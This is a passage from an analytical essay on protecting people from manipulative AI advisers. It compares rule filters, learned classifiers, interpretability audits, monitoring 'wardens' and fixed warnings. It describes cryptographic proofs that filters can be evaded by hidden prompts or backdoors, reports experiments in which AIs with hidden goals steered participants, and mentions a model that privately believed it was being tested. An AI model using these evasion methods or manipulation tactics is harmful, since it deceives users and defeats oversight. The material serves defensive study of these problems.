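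Randomness in the filter also gives the sender a reason to try again. If the filter blocks a message 75% of the time and draws a new threshold for each copy, at least one of four copies will get through about 68% of the time. To prevent this, the filter would have to keep each customer's threshold fixed for a while or treat near-copies as one message.

### Limits that cryptography sets

None of these games rules out a better filter that closes every gap. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no fast filter can do so. Their theorem about prompts concerns a filter that reads what a user writes before the model does. For any source of varied innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model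 can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The filter does much less computing than the model.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to let them through.
- The filter can't look inside the model when it screens a prompt.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, even for someone with many computers.

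Cryptographers generally find the assumption about puzzles plausible, though nobody has proved it. The assumption about speed matches common practice, because a filter as large as the model it guards would be slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models.

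The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes more broadly that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets fewer computing resources than capability. That may turn out to be true, but the proof covers only some models.

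Someone could try to get around the theorem by building a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that people would then have to make sure the filter was trustworthy, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the untrusted model. The savings customer, for example, could ask a trusted assistant which account to choose instead of using it to watch the bank's adviser. Ball and colleagues also show that even a filter with much more computing time than the model can fail if the model and the person writing the prompts share a secret key. They prove a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, assuming that a hidden mark in the text can survive the rewriting.

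Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs concerns a filter that reads what the model produces. For any language model, there is another model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that the other model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's. This holds even if the filter computes for longer than the model does. The theorem depends on the assumption that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, which they suggest thinking of as whether the output eventually proves harmful in the world. They point out that if harm were easy to recognise, the filter would be easy to build. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

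### From language models to human readers

The theorem about prompts doesn't fit a human customer well. This is a fairly safe inference from its assumptions. The theorem assumes a receiver who can do more computing than the filter and can therefore decode a message the filter can't. A person reading a chat can't do a calculation that is too long for a computer, and a hidden sales pitch has no effect on someone who never finds it.

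It fits much better if the customer sends an AI agent to compare the accounts and open one. A message from the bank could look ordinary to a small filter but contain an instruction that only the agent has the computing power to decode. Filtering the bank's messages would then be a poor defence on its own. The customer would do better to limit what the agent may do, for example by requiring approval before it opens an account.

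People's one advantage over a filter is that they have information it lacks. "Think about what happened to your father" might frighten a customer whose father lost his pension, but a filter without that information might not flag it. This loosely resembles a sender and receiver sharing a secret key. But the adviser also needs the information about the father, and if it came from the chat, a filter that reads the whole conversation can use it too.

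The theorem about outputs applies more naturally to advice for people, because it doesn't require the reader to compute anything. It fits advice whose harm nobody can work out in advance, such as on whether to leave a secure job and start a business. It doesn't fit the choice of savings account, because software with the official terms can calculate which account will pay more and recognise a bad recommendation.

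The theorem covers any efficient filter, so even for the harder kind of advice it gives no reason to prefer either rules or classifiers. A human expert who read the same text might do no better. The theorem also shows only that some measure of harm exists that a filter can't detect. Real harms may leave more clues, such as a commission the adviser earns when the customer says yes.

### What could weaken the strongest message

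A useful filter must always let some messages through. Defenders of filters can accept this and argue that any message that passes will be too weak to matter, too hard to find or no longer manipulative.

Changing a message to get past a rule can make it weaker. Graham relied on this when he said that spammers have to deliver their message, and disguises that cut a guarded model's science score from 74% to 32% show that the loss can be large. But it varies a great deal between rules. A ban on particular phrases hardly weakens the adviser, while short, slow replies reduce an AI's effect on opinions by about 30%. To decide which rules to keep, rule writers could ask a capable persuader to write the strongest messages it can under each rule, then test those messages on volunteers. They could drop a rule that made almost no difference to the strength of the new messages, even if it had blocked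 thousands of old ones.

Limiting attempts makes the strongest message harder to find, because the adviser has to discover both which messages pass and which of those work on people. In the invented table, the selected facts bring in 39 extra accounts and underselling brings in 36. If hardly anyone would open the bonus account without persuasion, the adviser would need to try each message on roughly 4,000 customers to have a good chance of telling which was better. A large bank could do that in a week, but a small fraudster probably couldn't. A persuader that can predict people's reactions, as some in the political experiments could, would need fewer trials.

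The filter is harder to test if it runs on a server that limits how many messages each sender can submit, and if it warns the customer without telling the adviser. The adviser would then have to guess the verdict from the customer's response. This protection conflicts with the case for readable rules, because anyone who can read and run a public rule list can test as many messages as they like.

Allowlists change the problem more thoroughly. A blocklist permits too many messages for anyone to search, so its owner can never be sure how strong the strongest one is. An allowlist is a fixed list of messages, so people can examine every entry. The theorem about prompts also doesn't apply to such a list, because the theorem assumes that innocent messages are highly varied. A choice among four messages carries at most two bits, which leaves almost no room to hide anything. Keeping the list secret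 has no benefit. The drawback is that an allowlist still blocks useful advice that nobody foresaw.

The most ambitious reply is that a well-aimed rule leaves nothing harmful to find. On this view, *e*(*m*) is the wrong thing to measure. An honest adviser who explains why the steady account is better may have a large effect on the customer and do no harm at all. If *h*(*m*) is the harm a message does, the filter should keep

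max *h*(*m*) over all *m* in *P*

as low as possible, and it doesn't matter how persuasive the permitted messages are.

For the savings customer, such a rule might require any message recommending an account to state how much the customer's money would grow to over their chosen period, both in that account and in the best one available. Software could check both figures against the official terms. The adviser could still recommend the bonus account, but only in a message showing that it would leave the customer with about £1,450 less than the best account would.

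This reply rejects an assumption that Hardt and colleagues, and Braverman and Garg, make in their strategic models, that changing someone's features never changes what that person deserves. Buying books, for example, doesn't make a child a better pupil. But a persuasion filter judges messages, and changing a message can make it honest. When the adviser adds the two figures to get past the filter, it corrects the omission rather than disguising it.

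The adviser may still talk the customer out of caring about £1,450, perhaps by calling the figures a technicality or praising the bank's app. The rule also works only because people agree on what a saver most needs to know and can calculate it. There is no equivalent figure that a rule could require for someone deciding whether to change careers or which party to vote for.

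## How large a rule set people can check

The savings customer can read three rules in under a minute. A list that covered every manipulation tactic in many wordings would be much longer, and somebody would have to keep it up to date. SpamAssassin needed hundreds of rules, and most of EasyList's blocking rules did nothing useful in ordinary browsing. The case for readable rules over classifiers rests on the assumptions that people can still check a list once it has grown and that nobody can read a classifier.

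### Three comment filters in 45 minutes

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people who couldn't program to build filters for YouTube comments. Most were undergraduates at two American universities. They imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral and attracted many comments. Each participant marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the study later tested each person's filters against their labels. Participants removed 35 comments on average. On half of the comments, at least a quarter of participants disagreed with the majority.

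Each participant then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labelling examples.** The participant marked more comments as "keep" or "remove", and a naive Bayes classifier learned from them. After each batch, the software picked the comments it was least sure about for the participant to label next.
- **Writing rules.** Each rule listed phrases to look for. It could require a phrase from each of two lists, and it could have exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and caught misspellings.
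- **Prompting a language model.** The participant described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 applied each description separately.

| Difference after 15 minutes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232 | +0.105 | +0.001 |
| Prompts minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205 | +0.141 | −0.003 |
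| Rules minus labels | +0.097 | −0.027 | +0.036 | −0.004 |

Prompts clearly won on recall and F1. The only other statistically significant difference was that rules had better precision than labels.

Prompts had higher recall than rules but hardly differed in accuracy, so they must also have removed more comments that participants wanted to keep. With 35 unwanted comments in every 100, a recall gain of 0.232 means that prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments and wrongly removed about eight more of the others. Not every participant would have accepted that trade. One said that missing an unwanted comment was far worse than losing a harmless one, but another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

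Prompts were also quicker, coming within 5% of their best F1 in five minutes on average and improving little after that. Recall for rules was still rising when time ran out. The gap in recall narrowed from 0.277 after five minutes to 0.232 after 15, but that change is within the margin of error, so the experiment can't show whether rules would have caught up in an hour.

One participant explained the gap by saying that a rule writer has to list all 1,000 unwanted words, while a language model needs only about ten of them as examples. Another tried to remove personal attacks on organisations by requiring one phrase from a list of attacks and one from a list of organisations. This didn't work well, because a comment can contain both without attacking the organisation. The savings customer's third rule, which looks for "guaranteed" near "return", has the same weakness. It would flag an honest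 adviser who writes "No return is guaranteed."

Participants understood the rules' mistakes best. The software showed which phrase had triggered which rule, and one participant preferred rules because "I know what's going into them". People could read their own prompts too, but they couldn't see how the model applied them. One prompt removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and its writer could only guess why. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into a prompt as an example, but the model still let that comment through.

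Seeing the cause of a mistake didn't always help people fix it. They could easily add a missing spelling, but not a rule that accounted for context. In all three systems, precision stopped improving well before the end. People writing rules or prompts tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing descriptions, which was harder. Some who were stuck on a prompt filled it with banned words, as if they were writing rules, and relied on the model to catch the variants.

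Wang and colleagues asked people which system they would want in real life and found no significant preference. Labelling was the least demanding, rules suited people who wanted to avoid a specific topic, and prompts suited people with clear but general wishes.

The comments came from a fixed collection, and their writers never learned what the filters blocked, so the experiment can't show which kind of filter would last longer against a sender who adapts. The language model was also much weaker than current ones. A bigger difference from the savings case is that participants could recognize unwanted comments, whereas a customer would probably mark the selected facts "keep".

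### Keeping rules working on Reddit

The mostly volunteer moderators who run Reddit's communities have maintained rule lists for years. Many use AutoModerator, a program Reddit adopted across the site in 2015, to check each post against rules they write. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators.

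MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that AutoModerator always catches a swear word that moderators have listed, and can tell the person posting what was wrong. But it also blocks posts that quote the word to discuss it, as happened in 2016 with an obscene remark by Donald Trump. People then have to ask a moderator to restore the post. Even so, one moderator of two communities with millions of followers called AutoModerator his most powerful tool. It can't analyse pictures, so he has it check the pictures' titles and look for patterns typical of automated accounts, such as the use of parentheses.

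Rules need a lot of attention after they are written. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator flags or deletes and handle complaints about it. According to *ModSandbox* (2022), which draws on surveys and on interviews with five moderators, people usually correct a rule only after it has made mistakes in public. The 2023 version of *ModSandbox* presents a tool that runs new rules on existing posts first and points out likely errors.

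Jhaver and colleagues also concluded that moderators need auditing tools to tune AutoModerator. This complicates the case for readable rules, because these moderators could read the rule list at any time, and many had written it themselves. They could see what the program would look for, but they couldn't predict from the rules which future posts would match.

Not everyone can read the rules, either. Moderators write many of them as regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns of text. For example, `clos(es|ing) (at|by)` matches "closes at", "closes by", "closing at" and "closing by". Wang and colleagues say that only people with some technical knowledge can use AutoModerator fully. Plain lists of words are easier to read but do less. The ADL, an American civil rights group, calls the word filters available to content creators "inadequate and time-consuming" in its report *Tools Against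 Harassment Empowering Content Creators*.

Reddit's moderators can learn of wrongly blocked messages more easily than the savings customer can. When AutoModerator wrongly removes a post, the person who wrote it often notices and complains, so the moderators find out which rule to fix. A persuasion filter might hide an honest adviser's message without the customer or the adviser knowing.

### When exceptions interact

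Even someone who understands every rule may not know what the whole list will do. A filter that applies *n* yes-or-no tests to a message has 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, which is about a million for 20 tests. The last SpamAssassin release in the spam study had 475 rules, so the number of possible combinations has 143 digits.

That number matters little if a single match is enough to flag a message. With the savings customer's three rules, seven of the eight combinations lead to a flag, and a message passes only if it matches none of the rules. Someone who understands each rule separately therefore understands the whole list.

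Exceptions can change this. Suppose the engineers word their exception for honest tax reminders as "Pass any message that mentions the end of the tax year." The exception and each of the three rules look reasonable, but the adviser can now write, "The tax year ends soon, and the 5% offer closes at midnight." Rule 1 should flag "closes at", but the exception overrides rule 1 as well as rule 2.

To find this mistake, an auditor has to look at rules and exceptions together. A list of *n* items contains

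*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs. That makes 190 pairs for 20 items and 112,575 for 475. At one minute per pair, an auditor could finish the shorter list in about three hours, but the longer one would take nearly a year of full-time work. If three items can interact, the longer list also has almost 18 million groups of three.

The engineers could avoid most of this work by attaching each exception to one rule, as Wang and colleagues did in their rule system. If the tax exception applied only to rule 2, rule 1 would still flag the adviser's new message. The auditor could then check each rule separately, along with its own exceptions, so 475 rules would take about eight hours at a minute each. The way rules combine can therefore affect checking time more than the number of rules does.

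The drawback of letting any single rule flag a message is that every rule has to be good enough to do so by itself. SpamAssassin avoids this by adding up points from different rules, but anyone checking the points has to consider which phrases might appear together.

Software can help with long lists of rules by showing the auditor every stored message where an exception overrode a rule. It can also search for rules that another rule always overrides, so that people can delete them. But it can't determine whether a particular override is a mistake, because that depends on what the message means.

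### Reading a network's neurons

A modern learned classifier is usually a neural network, made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network and produces one number, its activation. If people could say what each neuron does, they would better understand the classifier's criteria.

Many researchers had given up on this because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

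In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

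Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem confused have grown from one idea into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It found that about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

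Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI agents could write useful descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given such a description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing text that made the neuron fire from random text.

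Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the cases it sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely in prompts that have little in common, some about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so an auditor who relied on it would have missed this effect.

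Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistical methods appeared to show a response to human emotions. A convincing description of a neuron should therefore be tested against alternatives, as Goodfire did when it used descriptions to predict activations.

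*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, raises the question of whether the findings hold for unfamiliar patterns, nonsense and malicious prompts. This matters a lot for a filter, because an adaptive sender will look for messages that make the filter behave in ways its auditors didn't expect.

### From neurons to verdicts

These studies examined general language models, and none audited a persuasion filter. Reading a description of every neuron would also take a long time. Suppose a filter has a million neurons, each with one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. If Cammarata's percentages applied, between 40,000 and 80,000 of the two million descriptions would be missing. Reading the rest at one a minute would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

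The auditor would then face a worse version of the problem faced by someone who has read 475 rules one at a time. The auditor would have descriptions of what the parts do, but the verdict depends on how the parts combine, and in a neural network almost all of them can affect one another.

Explaining a single verdict would take less work, because only some neurons matter much for a given message. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that this left 320 neurons for each token in each layer. If the savings adviser's 25-word message were 30 tokens long, an auditor would still need to trace 9,600 activations in every layer. Small contributions could also decide a borderline case, and an adviser that has tested the filter will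 send messages that score just below the threshold.

Larger models may be even harder to check. *LLMs are not already clean* applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

Another approach has a language model do the reading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's activations in words and a third to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.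 But the training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not truthful description. Rudin's objection to explaining one black box with another would also apply.

Neurons could be more useful as parts of a simpler filter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models and used them to detect harmful text, without labelled examples or further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. People could read the descriptions of a few dozen neurons in an afternoon, but they couldn't predict verdicts as exactly as they can for "closes at", because a description only approximates what a neuron does. Nobody has tried such a filter on manipulation.

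An auditor can also check for a specific behaviour without working out how the whole filter works. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in further-trained models with the same neurons in the original versions, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Someone checking the savings customer's filter could use the same method to look for neurons that respond to the bank's name, then switch them off and see whether the filter becomes stricter with that bank's messages. This might expose crude favouritism, but it couldn't rule out a cryptographic backdoor. The auditor would need the filter's weights, and ideally those of the model it was trained from, which a supplier may refuse to hand over.

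## What happened when protective assistants and warnings were tested

A customer could understand every rule in a filter and still end up with the bonus account. To find out whether protection works, researchers have to let people talk with a persuasive AI, help only some of them, and compare their decisions. Several teams did this in 2026. Some showed people a fixed text, such as a warning before the chat, and others had a language model read the conversation and comment on it.

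Fixed warning text is very easy to audit because anyone can read all of it in advance. In effect, it is a filter whose only rule is to flag everything. A model that reads the chat can give no warning when the adviser is honest, but nobody can fully predict when it will do so.

### A model that watches and advises

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a monitoring model, which they call a warden, in a study of 120 people. Each person made four decisions after chatting with an AI: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant use, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to buy. In two of the four chats, picked at random, the AI (Gemini 3 Flash) had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home folder. In the other two, it helped honestly. Some participants also had a warden, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either stayed silent or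 sent them a private note after each of the AI's messages.

With a warden, people made the choice the manipulative AI wanted 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the funds task (the closest to the savings example), 39 for file access, and 38 for the business plan. For hiring, it was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

In simulations of 14 scenarios, with language models playing the people, even a weak warden cut the manipulator's success rate by an average of 21.2 points, from 34.7% with no warden to 13.5%. With a warden as capable as the manipulator, the rate was 10.8%. The simulated people were harder to manipulate than real ones, and in most of the tasks that could be compared, they followed the warden's advice more closely. The human trial is better evidence that a weaker model can protect people from a stronger one, though it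 tested only one pair of models.

The warden also did some harm when the AI was honest. People with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often, and in the simulations the loss was larger, at 14.8 points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the fund task, it encouraged people who were already worried about the worst case, and treated honest arguments for the best expected return as possible manipulation.

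Whether that is a good trade depends on how many advisers are manipulative. Suppose a bad decision costs the same whoever causes it, and let *q* be the share of conversations in which the AI has a hidden goal. The warden then prevents more bad decisions than it causes if

35.0*q* > 8.6(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 20%. With the figures from the simulations, it must be above about 40%. These are rough numbers from a small trial, but they suggest that a customer should switch the warden on for an adviser they have reason to distrust, and not leave it running in every chat.

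The manipulator had no chance to adapt to the warden. The manipulator's published prompt doesn't mention a warden, and the warden's notes were private. The manipulator could respond when someone pushed back, but it couldn't test which messages the warden let through. A bank that knew its customers used wardens would probably do better than this manipulator. The prompt also told the manipulator to keep its replies to two to four sentences, so short messages alone were not enough to protect people.

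It is unclear which part of the warden helped. Its notes often contained advice as well as warnings. In one note from the fund task, the warden advised the person to stick to their own calculations because these gave the best result. A list of suspicious phrases couldn't provide that kind of advice about the answer. When Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the notes with a fixed notice of risk, the manipulator's success was 23 points higher. A fixed instruction to watch for urgency, guilt, flattery and unsupported claims worked better than the notice, though several wardens beat it. Both comparisons used simulated people.

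### Warnings that never change

Fixed text has worked fairly well in tests with real people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. An AI tried to change each person's mind about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Before the chat, some participants read a general warning of about 50 words. It said that language models can have motives besides accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a sentence revealing which way this AI would argue.

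| Warning | Reduction in opinion change, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, first experiment | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General, second experiment | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Specific, second experiment | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Knowing the AI's direction made no significant difference (p = 0.86), although the intervals are wide enough that a useful difference is still possible. Across both experiments, the warnings cut opinion change by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because some of the remaining opinion change may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time even if nobody has persuaded them, and this moves their answers the same way as the AI, which usually argued against their starting view.

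The result for the general warning is encouraging for people who want protection they can audit. The savings customer's software could show the same 50-word warning before every chat, without knowing what the bank has told its adviser.

How well a warning works depends heavily on what it says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Opinions moved 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. They moved 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

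The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, said so afterwards. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this experiment suggests that such a notice does little to protect them from persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's general warning told people that somebody might have instructed the AI to persuade them, though, like the label, it didn't reveal the AI's instructions.

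Disclosing the instructions has a practical weakness, because the company has to supply them. The bank could write "This assistant explains our accounts" and leave out the rest. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Fixed warning text worked less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people chose an e-book to receive, and when an AI pushed certain titles, 61.2% picked one of them. Another group was told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In that group, 55.5% still picked a promoted book, a difference that could be due to chance.

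One possible reason is that shoppers who noticed the label had little reason to avoid the promoted books. The researchers chose those books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. The bonus account, however, is worse, so a savings customer might take a label more seriously. Still, this is the fixed-text trial most like the savings case, and it is a reason not to assume the political results carry over to sales.

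### What a warning costs an honest adviser

A fixed warning applies equally to honest and dishonest advisers, so it could make people discount good information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI as a whole. The estimate was a drop of 0.83 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a 2.35-point drop to a 0.69-point rise. But they didn't test whether the warning also made people learn less from an AI that was telling the truth, which they list as future work.

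*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to testing it. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message made the corrections 28% less effective and reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the message also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

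This message appealed to party loyalty, unlike a general warning about persuasion. A milder message, which said that AI models can have biases and that developers try to correct them, did significantly less damage, so a neutral warning may do little harm. But the experiment does show that a few sentences can make true information less convincing, and a fixed warning applies even to an adviser who deserves an exception.

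### Naming the tactic as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gave people far more detail than any of these warnings did. In its trial, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The AI always had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

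An interface called DISARM pointed out the AI's manipulative tactics to 238 of the participants. After the AI's third reply, the interface showed them a notice they couldn't skip, which warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and then a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and the hidden motive behind it. Participants could also open a summary that counted the tactics used so far.

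The researchers settled on this design after 12 people tried an early version. The testers hardly used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic, but they did notice tags right below the words they were reading. The researchers also made the AI subtler, because testers had spotted the first version's tactics so easily that the flags added little.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People with DISARM also trusted the AI's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0.

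In more than half of their messages, these people pushed back in some way, though they rarely challenged the AI's motives. The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages that people sent while using DISARM, and a message could count in more than one group:

| What the person did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% |
| Argued with what the AI had claimed | 28.4% |
| Tried to change how it answered, for example by asking for other options | 24.0% |
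| Reacted with doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

The more often people carried on without resisting, the further they tended to move towards the AI's aim (r = 0.28). This doesn't show that resisting protected people, because those who were harder to persuade may have resisted more.

The 78% figure is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction, because the AI told the interface which tactics it was using, and a bank's adviser wouldn't do that. Every participant also faced a manipulative AI, so the trial can't show how DISARM would affect an honest one.

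It is also hard to say how much the tags added. The notice that nobody could skip resembles the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, which cut persuasion roughly in half without tags. If the notice did as much here, the tags, explanations and summary would account for only about 30 of the 78 percentage points. Testing this would require a group that saw only the notice.

### A briefing compared with a live warning

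*AI Watchdog* did compare fixed text with a model in one experiment. In it, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an AI. Its script called for manipulation in ten of its 28 replies, for example by flattering the person or favouring one brand. The person then had to accept or reject what the AI had suggested. There were 30 people in each group:

| Protection | Share of the AI's steered suggestions that people followed |
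|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Fixed briefing on five tactics before the tasks | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable live warning was significantly better than no protection. In one task, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got this warning.

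The live warning did 6.3 points better than the briefing, but the groups were too small to show which approach protects people more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 4 points in the briefing's favour to 17 in the warning's favour. The live warning that required a written answer did slightly worse than the briefing.

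The live warnings came from a language model that applied written definitions of the five tactics. When the researchers chose it from nine candidates, its labels matched their script on 92% of replies. During the experiment, the match fell to about 80%. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the model missed an average of 1.27 of the ten scripted manipulations and flagged 4.07 of the other 18 replies. Judged against the script, about a third of its warnings were wrong. A few of those may have been right, because the AI writing the replies didn't always follow the script. If 1% of replies were manipulative, only about 4% of warnings would be right at the same error rates.

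The warning had some effect despite being so unreliable, which is surprising. Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the live warnings didn't change this. Perhaps the warnings made people more cautious in general, without helping them see which messages to distrust. If so, warnings at random moments might have worked nearly as well, and the quality of the detector would matter less than it seems.

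The researchers warn against a monitor that changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. They call it "a second layer of persuasion", which a company with the wrong incentives could use to steer people. They therefore want independent audits of both the monitor and the AI it watches.

### The trial that nobody has run

No published trial appears to have tested a rule-based filter and a learned classifier against the same adaptive persuader. A survey of AI-written phishing, also titled *SoK*, ran ten detectors, including SpamAssassin and several learned models, on the same messages. Nine did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. But no sender adapted to each detector, and the researchers didn't measure what readers did. The human trials described here also didn't let the persuader practise against the protection.

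The savings example would suit such a trial, because software can calculate the right answer. Participants could receive a payment that depends on how much their chosen account would earn, so that a bad choice costs them something. The trial would need several other features:

- **Honest advisers.** Half of the advisers should have no hidden goal. Otherwise a filter that scares people away from all advice would look like the best one.
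- **Equal resources.** The people who write the rules and the people who train the classifier should get the same time, the same example messages and the same official account terms. A classifier that can read the terms would have an unfair advantage over rules that can't.
- **The same warning.** Both filters should trigger identical words on the screen, so that any difference comes from which messages they flag.
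- **Simple comparisons.** One group should see only a fixed general warning, and another should get warnings at random moments, as often as the real filters give them. A filter that can't beat these groups isn't worth its complexity. A further group could have a channel limit, such as a compulsory form with each account's terms.
- **A persuader that learns.** Before each round, the adviser should be able to send a fixed number of test messages to the filter and see which customers it won over in the previous round. It should also be able to read any rules that the filter's owner would publish in real life. The filter's builders could then respond before the next round.

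The researchers should report every round separately, because a filter that works in the first round may be useless by the fifth. To measure how much persuasiveness the adviser loses by evading a filter, they could show the adviser's original and rewritten messages to new participants with no filter in place. If the rewritten messages sold just as many bonus accounts, evading the filter would not have made the adviser less persuasive. They could also test whether people can audit each filter by giving them its criteria and asking them to predict its decisions on new messages.

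A trial like this would be expensive. If 30% of customers chose the wrong account with one filter and 40% with the other, the researchers would need about 350 people per filter in every round to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of 5 points, they would need nearly 1,400. Simulated customers would be much cheaper, but Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single model poorly predicted people's choices.
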